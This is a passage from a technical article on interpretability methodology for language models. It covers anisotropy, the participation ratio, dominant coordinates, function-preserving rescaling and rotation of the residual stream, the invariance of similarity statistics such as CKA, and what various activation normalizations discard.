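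Other evidence points to training. Parupudi classed Mistral-7B as having a dominant coordinate but put SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the same model trained further to produce text embeddings, in the well-spread group. The two share an architecture, so training must have made the difference. The training objective alone doesn't determine the group either, since E5-Mistral has a dominant coordinate despite similar embedding training, and multilingual BERT has none despite being an ordinary language model. This classification uses the share of variance in one coordinate, so a model in the well-spread group could still have a high average cosine.

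*Shape of learning*, a summary by the research institute AIRI of work presented in 2024, describes an anisotropy peak that grows with further training. Encoders, which process a whole text at once and also use self-attention, stayed locally isotropic almost throughout.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, try to explain when the anisotropy appears. In ten models, they found the few directions in which early activations varied most, then measured how much of the training gradient fell along them. Early in training, the gradient was often ten or more times stronger per dimension along these directions than in another subspace of the same size. This concentration generally weakened later, so they suggest that early training creates the anisotropy and later updates preserve it. The timing is plausible, but the alignment partly follows from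 how gradients are computed. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products with the activations that enter it, so it will tend to be larger along directions where those activations vary more.

Attention probably makes it easy for a model to become anisotropic, and training determines how anisotropic it becomes. The amount of anisotropy differs between models and changes during training, so a researcher can't count on its effects canceling when comparing models or checkpoints.

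### What the participation ratio counts

The participation ratio, introduced earlier as a measure of effective dimension, is even more sensitive to a dominant direction. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along principal axis i, its formula becomes

PR = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) interprets the ratio as the number of equally active dimensions. If n axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio equals n. If one of the n then shrinks, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of the rank. Squaring the variance shares gives the largest one most of the influence. If a single direction holds half the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.5² = 4, even if the other half is spread over thousands of directions.

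Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, computed the ratio before and after standardization, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | PR, raw | PR, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

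Before standardization, OLMo-3 uses 29 times as many dimensions as Llama. Afterward, the two are nearly equal. Standardization also more than doubles OLMo-3's ratio, even though OLMo-3 has no dominant coordinate, so standardization does more than remove outliers.

The largest coordinates alone don't explain why the raw ratios are so low. If one direction holds 32% of the variance, the ratio can still be as high as 9.8, whereas a ratio of 1.5 means that the leading direction holds at least two thirds of the variance. This is probably because the percentages describe single coordinates, while the ratio counts principal directions, which can combine several coordinates. If a few massive coordinates rise at the same tokens, they form one direction.

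Many models are less extreme. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. By the same arithmetic, the ratio can be at most about 120 when the share is 9% and about 35 when it is 17%, so the limit can still matter.

The ratio also depends heavily on which tokens are included. In the earlier example of a 512-token text, the first token's vector is so long that it contributes about 95% of the total squared length, so the ratio is about 1.1 however varied the other 511 tokens are. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports this effect in real models. An entropy-based measure of dimension drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, mainly because of massive activations, typically on the start token. A plot of dimension against depth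 can therefore seem to show the model compressing its representation of a text when most of the change comes from one token.

A low ratio isn't always an artifact. At the last control token before the model's reply, Reblitz-Richardson measured raw ratios of 14.7 for OLMo-3, 8.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. No coordinate dominated there in OLMo-3 (the largest held 0.2% of the variance), so its activations do vary in few directions at that position. At positions within the request, the same texts gave ratios between 27 and 97. Qwen's were 33 and 42, depending on how the tokens were combined, compared with 1.0 in the table. Even the collapse therefore depends on which texts and tokens are used.

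The number of samples also limits the ratio, which cannot exceed n − 1 for n activations. With 64 samples, it can indicate at most 63 dimensions, so comparing it with a ratio from 10,000 samples would be misleading even within one model.

### Why projections lose their baseline

A coordinate that has the same value in every text cancels out of a difference-of-means concept direction, but one that varies adds sampling noise. Suppose a dominant coordinate has a standard deviation of 30, 100 others each have a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher averages 100 texts for each mean. Sampling noise alone gives the difference of means a component of about 30 × √(2/100) ≈ 4.2 along the dominant coordinate, compared with about 1.4 along all the others combined. Directions for two unrelated concepts, extracted from separate sets of texts, could then be nearly parallel or nearly opposite by chance.

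Reblitz-Richardson found an absolute cosine of 0.90 in Qwen2.5-7B between raw directions from an ethics dataset and from other moral content, and attributed it to the dominant coordinates. The two concepts are related, so some of the similarity may be real.

Researchers judge such overlaps by comparing them with those of random directions. For example, they may test whether a refusal direction lies in a three-dimensional subspace of moral concepts by measuring the fraction of its length that falls inside the subspace. For a uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions, that fraction would be about √(3/4,096) ≈ 0.03, which almost any direction extracted from activations could exceed. A fairer baseline draws random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so that they tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most.

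A dominant coordinate makes this fairer baseline useless. In the example just given, a typical random draw has a component of about 30 along the dominant coordinate and a length of 10 in everything else. Nearly all the draws therefore point close to the same axis, in one direction or the other, and the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.9 or −0.9. Any subspace containing that axis captures almost all of a typical draw's length. A concept direction with 60% of its length in the subspace would then score below chance, although 60% would be remarkable in a well-spread space.

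On Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of the random draws fell below 0.92 for projection onto the moral subspace and below 0.995 for the cosine between two directions. On Llama-3.1-8B these thresholds were 0.36 and 0.90, and on OLMo-3 the threshold was 0.26. An overlap of 0.5 could therefore be significant in one model but not in another. A researcher who compared only whether each result was significant might conclude that the two models organize morality differently.

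A projection test can be checked on a direction that certainly belongs to the subspace. At OLMo-3's last token before the reply, known moral directions had projections of 0.40 to 0.47 onto the moral subspace, below the random threshold of 0.557. Because the test missed even these directions, a low score for refusal would have been uninformative. The cause here was the low effective dimension at that position. With a participation ratio of 14.7, a random direction already has about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 of its length in a typical three-dimensional subspace. Standardization barely lowered the threshold.

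### One token and a conclusion about 16 models

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, give an example of a cross-model conclusion that depends on the first token. They wanted to know how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. For each of 16 models, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each of 10,000 passages, then compared the layers using centered kernel alignment, a similarity statistic that ignores rotation and overall scale. They combined the similarities into an effective depth, which is 1 if all L layers are alike and L if no two are.

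Each layer adds to what is already in the stream, so successive states are similar even when the updates are unrelated. Unrelated updates of equal size would give an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), slightly under 2. The study reports that fifteen models fell 21% to 44% below this reference, while Gemma-3-12B was 17% above it, as if its layers were unusually distinct.

To see whether the first token mattered, they repeated the measurement twice, once with only the second token of each passage and once with every token's activation scaled to unit length.

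| Model | First token's norm relative to the others, at its peak | Average of all tokens | Second token only | Tokens at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 11× | −17.0% | +41.6% | +34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310× | +23.9% | +41.0% | +41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 203× | +21.1% | +33.4% | +42.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5× | +41.2% | +34.5% | +41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4× | +40.9% | +16.4% | +44.3% |

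Positive numbers mean a model is below the reference. Gemma is no longer an exception under either change. Scaling tokens to unit length also removes the apparent difference between Llama and OLMo-2. The second-token test changes more than intended because it replaces a whole passage with a single token. That probably explains the large drop for Qwen3.5-9B, whose first token is only moderately long. Scaling the tokens is the cleaner test, but it does not make all models alike. Gemma-3-27B moves from 8% above the reference to only 7% below it.

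In the same study, the gap for Pythia-1.4B shrinks during training, from about 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion. Much of this decline may come from the sink token's activation growing longer, rather than from the layers becoming more distinct. Scaling each token's activation to unit length in the finished model brings the gap back to 42%, and McClendon and colleagues found that massive activations at the sink develop during the training of Pythia models. Repeating the unit-length test on the early checkpoints would show whether this explanation is right.

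### When only the dominant coordinate moves

In the example with 100 ordinary coordinates and one shared coordinate of 30, suppose further training raises the shared coordinate to 60 and changes nothing else in the activations. Suppose also that a text has a projection of 3 onto a concept direction that lies entirely within the ordinary coordinates.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
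| Cosine of two unrelated texts | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Cosine of two related texts (r = 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Projection on the concept direction | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cosine with the concept direction | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| Projection if the direction is slightly tilted | 6.0 | 9.0 |

In the last row, the concept direction has a component of 0.1 along the shared coordinate, which could result from imperfect extraction. Depending on the measurement, a researcher could report that training made all texts more alike, halved the concept's strength, left it unchanged or increased it by half.

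The participation ratio stays at 100 here because the shared coordinate doesn't vary. If its standard deviation were 3 before training and 6 afterwards, the ratio would fall from 66 to 13. That would look like a collapse of the whole representation, although the other 100 coordinates varied exactly as much as before.

Comparing the cosine's separate terms at the two checkpoints helps locate the change, since only the shared coordinate's term grows. That growth can still affect the model. In a pre-norm model, doubling the shared coordinate roughly halves the ordinary ones in the normalized copy that each block receives, and the lower cosine with the concept direction correctly reflects this smaller input. The model's output could stay the same if the next layer's gains and weights had grown to compensate, but we can't tell from the activations alone whether they have.

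## Which differences in activations make no difference to the model?

Some changes to a model's weights alter its activations but leave its output the same on every text. Researchers call these changes function-preserving reparameterizations. They provide a strict test for any statistic computed from activations, because a statistic that differs between two models with identical behavior can't be describing that behavior. Nearly all current language models allow two such changes, rescaling the residual stream and rotating it.

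### Rescaling the stream

In a pre-norm model, the residual stream starts as the embedding x₀, and each block adds to it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(Norm(xₗ))

Choose a positive constant k and multiply the embedding and every block's output by it. For a block, this only requires multiplying its last weight matrix and bias by k. The stream now starts at k·x₀. If the stream is k·xₗ when it reaches a block, normalization removes the k, so the block does the same computation as before and writes k times its old output. The stream after the block is

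k·xₗ + k·Fₗ(Norm(k·xₗ)) = k·(xₗ + Fₗ(Norm(xₗ))) = k·xₗ₊₁

The same argument applies at every block, so the whole stream is k times as long as before. A final normalization layer removes this factor before the model scores possible next tokens, so the output doesn't change.

Checkpoint B in the invented example, where every number had doubled, could be checkpoint A with k = 2. The model's behavior does not determine k.

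The result is exact except for a small constant ε, often around 10⁻⁵, which normalization layers add to the mean square of the coordinates to avoid dividing by zero. If the mean square is 1, ε is negligible. Scaling the activations by k = 0.01 lowers the mean square to 0.0001, so ε is a tenth of it and the normalized vector comes out about 5% shorter. Multiplying ε by k² makes the result exact again.

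Scaling the residual stream by a factor k leaves the model's function unchanged only if everything written to it scales by k. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that rescaling only the embeddings changes the function, because they then make up a different share of the stream. In models that also use the embedding matrix to score the next token, the gain of the last normalization layer must be divided by k to compensate.

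This rescaling uses the same constant at every layer, so it preserves the ratio of norms between any two layers and can't remove GPT-2 XL's growth of about 4.5% per layer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a version with a different constant at each layer. That version also preserves the model's function, but it needs an extra multiplier on the path that carries the stream past each block, which a plain pre-norm model lacks. For a given architecture, the relative growth of a network's norms is therefore well defined, but their overall size is not.

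### Rotating the stream

The second change multiplies every activation by an orthogonal matrix Q. This rotates the activations, sometimes with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that adjusting the weights of an RMSNorm transformer can compensate for any such Q, leaving the model's output unchanged.

First, rotate the embeddings and the output of every block, so that the stream is Qx wherever it used to be x. RMSNorm without gains only divides by length, which the rotation preserves, so Norm(Qx) = Q·Norm(x). Then replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation:

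WQᵀ · Norm(Qx) = WQᵀQ · Norm(x) = W · Norm(x)

Each block receives the same numbers as before, and so does the matrix that scores the next token.

The learned gains of RMSNorm limit which rotations are possible, because they stretch some coordinates more than others, and stretching before a rotation is different from stretching after it. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix W removes this limit and makes any rotation possible. Folding means multiplying column i of W by the gain gᵢ and setting all the gains to 1, which leaves the model's computation unchanged.

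A rotation can remove a massive activation. If one coordinate out of 4,096 has the value 1,000 and the rest are near zero, a suitable rotation gives every coordinate a magnitude of about 1,000/√4,096 ≈ 16. The vector no longer meets the Sun criterion, but the model behaves exactly as before. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to remove outliers so that a model can run with 4-bit numbers.

LayerNorm allows fewer rotations because it also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. That mean is the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the rotation must leave this direction in place. But LayerNorm discards this component before any block can use it, so one can delete it from the embeddings and all block outputs. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) shows that the result is an equivalent RMSNorm model, which allows any rotation.

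For the same reason, adding a constant to every coordinate of a LayerNorm model's stream changes cosines but not the model's output. In GPT-2-base, which has a width of 768, adding 10 to every entry of the position embeddings would do this. Suppose two unrelated activations each have norm 100 and coordinates that average to zero, and their cosine is 0. The shift adds the same vector of length 10 × √768 ≈ 277 to both, which raises their cosine to 0.88. Subtracting each activation's own mean before computing the cosine avoids the problem.

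### The invariance criterion

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, states the resulting criterion. If T is a statistic meant to describe a model's function, and X holds the activations of a set of tokens, one per row, then

T(XR) = T(X)

for every rotation R that the architecture allows. The same reasoning applies to rescaling. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat these changes as a minimum: a researcher may require a statistic to survive more of them than the architecture allows, but not fewer.

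The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, since a statistic that always equals 7 satisfies it. It differs from measurement invariance in psychometrics, despite the similar name.

### A pipeline that depends on the coordinates

Karasan tested a method for judging whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method standardizes the activations of the passage's tokens and finds their principal components. It then measures how much of the answer's activation lies in the subspace spanned by the leading components and accepts the passage if this score exceeds a threshold.

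Parallel analysis, a technique from the 1960s, determines how many components to keep. It shuffles each coordinate's values across tokens independently, which destroys the correlations between coordinates but preserves the values of each one. It then keeps leading components for as long as their variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the variance obtained from the shuffled data.

The experiment compared five models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters with five rotated versions of each on three question-answering datasets. This gave 75 comparisons, each using 100 passages. On test prompts, the rotated models produced the same tokens as the originals, and their log-probabilities matched to within 0.0001.

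In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of passages and the accept-or-reject decision changed for 26%. Random shuffling doesn't explain these changes. When Karasan reran the method on four of the unrotated models with a new random seed, none of 1,200 decisions changed.

The 26% depends partly on the threshold, which Karasan set on the original model and did not readjust after rotation. If a rotation moves all the scores up or down together, many decisions can flip even though the passages keep their order. Karasan also made a comparison that needs no threshold, checking for each question whether the passage with the evidence scored higher than the one without it. Rotation reversed the order in a median of 10% of cases, which is a smaller effect but still a large one for a change that makes no difference to the model.

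A further control traced the changes in component counts to the shuffled data. Without standardization, a rotation does not change the variances of the principal components, so only the shuffled data can differ, and 1,141 of 1,200 component counts still changed.

Rotating data doesn't change their shape, but it can change how many components parallel analysis keeps. The method keeps a component only if its variance exceeds a reference computed after shuffling each coordinate separately. Suppose data with two coordinates have all their variance, say 10, along one line. If that line lies along the first coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance at 10. The real component's variance is also 10, so parallel analysis keeps no components. If we rotate the data by 45°, each coordinate has a variance of 5, and after shuffling no direction has a variance much above 5. The real component still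 has a variance of 10, so parallel analysis keeps it.

Karasan also proved that no other way of shuffling can fix this. Suppose a procedure produces reference data from the activations alone, always preserves the values in each coordinate, and rotates its output whenever the input is rotated. A rotation can turn any direction into the first coordinate, so the procedure must preserve the values along every direction. Together, those values determine the whole set of points. The reference data must then be the original data with the tokens in a different order, so it keeps all the original correlations and is useless as a reference.

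The theorem applies only when any rotation is allowed, so it doesn't cover LayerNorm models in their original form. It also doesn't rule out procedures that change the coordinate values, such as drawing the reference from a normal distribution with the same total variance. The random directions used earlier as a baseline for overlaps between concepts, which are drawn with the same covariance as the activations, also rotate with the data.

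In this task, making the score invariant to rotation did not reduce its performance. Karasan built two alternative scores from dot products between tokens, which a rotation preserves. Their median AUROCs (the probability that a passage with the evidence scores higher than one without it) were 0.70 and 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the original method. The log-probability of the answer, which requires no activations, reached 0.69.

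### Which statistics survive

The table below applies the criterion to common statistics of the residual stream. Its entries hold if concept directions are extracted again after each change and, in LayerNorm models, each activation's mean is subtracted first. The last column covers any invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions more than others.

| Statistic | Rescaling | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
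|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | no | yes | no |
| Ratio of norms at two layers | yes | yes | no |
| Value of a single coordinate | no | no | no |
| Largest coordinate ÷ median coordinate | yes | no | no |
| Projection onto a concept direction | no | yes | no |
| Cosine similarity | yes | yes | no |
| Participation ratio | yes | yes | no |
| Participation ratio after standardizing coordinates | yes | no | no |
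| Centered kernel alignment | yes | yes | no |
| Canonical correlation | yes | yes | yes |

Standardizing coordinates made the participation ratios of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B less extreme, but it also makes the ratio depend on the coordinate system. The standardized ratio can still be useful as a description of the activations in one particular set of coordinates.

Without a penalty on its weights, a linear probe gives the same scores when it is refitted after any invertible linear map of the activations. Most probes are fitted with a penalty on large weights, so rescaling the activations can change their scores. If the activations double, the probe can produce the same scores with weights half as large, which cuts a penalty on squared weights to a quarter. The same penalty strength therefore restrains the probe less on the larger activations.

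Some parts of a transformer allow arbitrary invertible linear maps, though the residual stream does not. In an attention head, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves their dot products, and so the attention weights, unchanged. Yao and colleagues point out that this makes the cosine between two keys arbitrary. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that behave identically. Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

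Most current models use gated MLP blocks. In these blocks, as Li and Shen (2026) note in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, multiplying a hidden neuron's ungated input by any nonzero number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the block's output. A neuron whose activation is twice as large in one model as in another may therefore have the same effect in both.

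Li and Shen use these freedoms, including rotating and rescaling the stream, to align separately trained models before averaging their weights. When they did this with 160-million-parameter language models, the averaged models were almost as good as the originals on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between two training runs comes from different coordinates, at least in small models.

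### The cost of invariance

Canonical correlation analysis gives the same similarity score after any change in the table. It finds a weighted sum of one model's coordinates and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the same texts, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations.

Allowing any invertible linear map between two models' activations can make the models look identical. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts, some linear map will typically turn one model's activations into the other's exactly, whatever the two models have learned. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Kornblith and colleagues that no measure unaffected by invertible linear maps can distinguish models when coordinates outnumber texts. Using many more texts than coordinates avoids this extreme case.

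Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Gahtan and colleagues used to compare layers, is less permissive. If X and Y hold two models' activations on the same n texts, with the mean of each coordinate subtracted, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The highest possible score is 1. The two models can have different widths, because CKA in effect compares the dot products between texts in one model with those in the other.

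*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) finds that ordinary CKA is high even for random data when coordinates outnumber samples. For two sets of independent random activations of width d, measured on n texts, the expected value is about d/(d + n). With d = 4,096, that is 0.80 for 1,000 texts and 0.04 for 100,000. A debiased version corrects this and is the better default, especially for comparing models of different widths.

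Debiased CKA is still biased when researchers record only some of the coordinates, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). This mostly affects neuroscience, because all of a language model's activations are available. High-variance directions dominate CKA, which is a greater concern for language models. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can push their CKA toward zero.

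Depending on where the activations were measured, CKA can also count differences that don't matter to the model. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescaled individual neurons in three image-recognition networks and adjusted the other weights so that the outputs stayed the same. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value, including CKA, scored the rescaled networks as exactly equivalent to the originals. Canonical correlation would have, but it has the weakness just described.

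A measure that is invariant to linear maps can sometimes still tell models apart. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the two families solve this task with different mechanisms.

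For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by altering components that the task doesn't use. They tested whether a model's activations were closer, up to a linear map, to those of its own variants than to those of another model. Their score is 1 when two models can't be told apart by their activations. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. The variants probably help a great deal, because they show how much activations can differ between models with the same mechanism.

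### Trained models have preferred coordinates

A good objection to this is that nobody rotates a model between two checkpoints, and training does not choose coordinates at random. Elhage and colleagues showed that a rotated model works as well as the original, but they also found that the original coordinates are special.

Their evidence was the kurtosis of each activation's coordinates, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If the coordinates had no special role, the kurtosis should be close to 3, the value for a normal distribution. In a trained model with 200 million parameters, it was far higher, and after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as causes, which left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause.

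*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) supports this suspicion. It trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under plain gradient descent, each pair stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. Adam's steps depend on the coordinates because it scales each weight's update separately. The experiment only tested rotations within heads, but the same argument applies to the residual stream.

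Leaving the learned gains in place, instead of folding them into the weights, also rules out most of the rotations that would otherwise make no difference to the model. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, the only rotations left are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. This condition held in all five public checkpoints Sweeney examined.

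Further training seems to preserve even the order and signs of the coordinates. Sweeney matched coordinates between related models by how strongly their activations correlated over the same texts. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number and sign. Between the base model and its instruction-tuned version, all of them did.

The match even reveals a model's ancestry. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from the mathematics model:

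| Compared with | Coordinates that match themselves |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (its parent) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B (a sibling of the parent) | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B (a separate pretraining run) | 0.2% |

Separate pretraining runs have almost no individual coordinates in common. When Sweeney matched the coordinates of Qwen2-0.5B with those of Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 28 of 896 had the same partner and sign across three kinds of text.

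A researcher can reasonably report that coordinate 138 grew between two checkpoints of the same run. Yao and colleagues accept such statements as facts about a particular trained network, but say the researcher must show that a pattern holds across seeds and training runs before claiming anything more general. The coordinates of massive activations would fail this test because they depend on the random seed.

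Ordinary training changes the size of activations, as the weight decay experiments showed, though it doesn't rotate the stream arbitrarily. A tool built on one checkpoint can therefore fit another poorly even when their coordinates match. Sweeney applied a sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B to the mathematics version of that model. Leaving the coordinates unchanged worked better than any fitted realignment, but the normalized reconstruction error was still 0.67, where 0 is perfect.

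## Which normalization should be used, and what does each discard?

Researchers can normalize recorded activations to remove differences in size, offset or shape before comparing two models. This can also remove a real effect of training, so it matters what each option discards. Most options need a reference sample, a set of texts used to calculate the mean or spread to correct for.

In the table, h is an activation, μ is the mean activation over the reference sample, σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, C is the covariance matrix, u₁ to uₖ are the leading principal components, and g is the learned gain of a normalization layer.

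| Normalization | Formula | Corrects | Leaves | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit length | h / ‖h‖ | differences in scale between tokens, layers and models | shared mean, dominant coordinates | any meaning in an activation's length |
| Layer average | h / average ‖h‖ | overall scale of a layer | differences in length between tokens, dominant coordinates | any real change in overall scale |
| Mean subtraction | h − μ | shared offset | unequal spread of coordinates | whatever all the reference texts have in common |
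| Standardization | (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ | offset and unequal spread of coordinates | correlations between coordinates | relative spread of coordinates |
| Removing dominant directions | (h − μ) − Σⱼ (uⱼ · (h − μ)) uⱼ | offset and the strongest directions | unequal spread of the other directions | everything along the removed directions |
| Whitening | C^(−1/2) (h − μ) | offset, unequal spread and correlations | differences in shape beyond mean and covariance | relative spread of all directions |
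| The model's own layer (RMSNorm) | √d · h / ‖h‖ ⊙ g | scale, in the way the model does | shared mean | any meaning in an activation's length |

### Dividing by a length

Suppose the activations of two tokens in a layer point in the same direction and have norms of 50 and 150. Scaling each to unit length makes them identical. Dividing both by the layer's average norm, say 100, gives lengths of 0.5 and 1.5, so the second token's projection is still three times the first's.

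Dividing by a layer average is also reversible. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* uses a variant that computes one mean and one standard deviation per layer over all texts, tokens and coordinates. It fixes these numbers in advance and undoes the scaling before inserting an activation into a model. The mean is a single number, so subtracting it does not remove the average activation vector.

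An average norm depends heavily on which tokens it includes. At three quarters of the depth of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that the standard deviation of the norm was 7% of its mean for last prompt tokens and 479% for all prompt tokens. The first token's very large norm causes much of this spread, and it raises the average more in shorter texts. In the earlier example with a first token of norm 10,000, the average was 119 for a 512-token text, but it would be 298 for a 50-token text. Using the median norm or leaving out the attention sinks avoids this problem.

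### Is length a nuisance?

The angle and norm study tested whether an activation's length carries information about concepts. It trained linear probes on raw activations, on the same activations scaled to unit length, and on the norm alone. It used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. In all 28 combinations, the unit-length probe scored within 0.9 percentage points of the raw one. The norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

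These are the accuracies for four of the models on movie reviews, with the spread of the norm at last prompt tokens:

| Model | Standard deviation of norm ÷ mean | Raw | Unit length | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 87.3% | 86.9% | 53.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 52.4% |

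In the Llama and Qwen models, activation norms vary so little that dividing by them hardly changes the data, and raw and unit-length probes should have similar accuracy. Gemma-2-9B-it is a better test because its norms vary widely, even at last tokens. Its unit-length probes were still almost as accurate as its raw ones.

This is good evidence that activation length isn't needed to tell positive from negative reviews, or toxic from harmless comments. It is weaker evidence about degree, because the datasets have only two classes, and activation length could still distinguish a mildly toxic comment from a very toxic one. A linear probe on the norm would also miss a class in which some activations were unusually long and others unusually short.

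*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) replaced every coordinate of the final activation with +1 or −1, according to its sign. This gives all activations the same length and removes differences in size between coordinates. Four models kept 56% to 94% of their accuracy at placing the right next token among their top five guesses. The paper interprets signs as content and magnitudes as confidence. However, using only the 800 largest coordinates worked at least as well as using all of them, so the relative sizes of coordinates seem to show which ones matter.

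Length also affects what the model does with an activation. In another experiment, the angle and norm study rotated activations toward a concept direction until they reached a chosen cosine, changed their length, and then measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity was 152 times its normal value with the original length and 84 times with activations 20% longer. At a cosine of 0.1, length made almost no difference (1.10 and 1.12 times). The effect on the concept changed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested.

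Lengthening a vector scales the concept and everything else in it equally, so the study's suggestion that a longer vector has more room for other information is doubtful. If blocks normalize their input, the next block receives the same vector either way, and extra length can matter only by making later blocks' additions a smaller part of the residual stream. It isn't clear why that should help fluency, but it means that scaling activations to unit length discards something that affects the output.

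### Subtracting the mean and standardizing

Subtracting the mean activation removes whatever all the reference texts share. In the earlier example with a coordinate fixed at 30, this would lower the cosine of two unrelated texts from 0.9 to about 0. If the coordinate had mean 0 and standard deviation 30 instead, subtracting the mean would change nothing, and that coordinate would still determine which texts look similar.

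Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines between words with human ratings of word similarity from four datasets. Mean subtraction brought the cosines substantially closer to the ratings in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary widely. Standardization helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers and was the most successful method they tried. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the activation helped in every layer and needs no reference sample, but it often did less well than standardization.

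Standardization only reduces a dominant direction if that direction lies along a few coordinates. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and 100 others have a standard deviation of 1, standardizing makes all 101 equal. If the same data is first rotated so that the dominant direction is spread evenly over the coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of about 9.9. Standardizing then divides them all by about 3.1, and the dominant direction stays as strong relative to the others as it was before. A rotation like this need not change the model's behavior. Standardization works in practice because trained models tend to have outliers in particular coordinates.

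It also gives every coordinate the same weight, so one with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as much as one with a standard deviation of 10, even if most of the smaller coordinate's variation is rounding error.

### Removing dominant directions

All-but-the-top, a 2018 method, subtracts the mean and removes roughly the first *d*/100 principal components, or seven for the models Timkey and van Schijndel tested. It usually helped, but the results depended on the number of components removed. In RoBERTa, removing one worked better than removing seven. In GPT-2's final layer, no number gave a significant improvement.

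Anything along a removed direction is lost, but a researcher can set the component aside instead of deleting it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with the first principal component, which held up to 99.9% of the variance in the models they studied. A standard sparse autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. If the first component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

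error outside the first component ≈ total error / (1 − w)

A change in w between two checkpoints can therefore change the total error even if the autoencoder reconstructs everything else equally well. Delisle and Tan trained new autoencoders on activations without the component and added it back to the output. This reduced the error outside that component by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models they tested.

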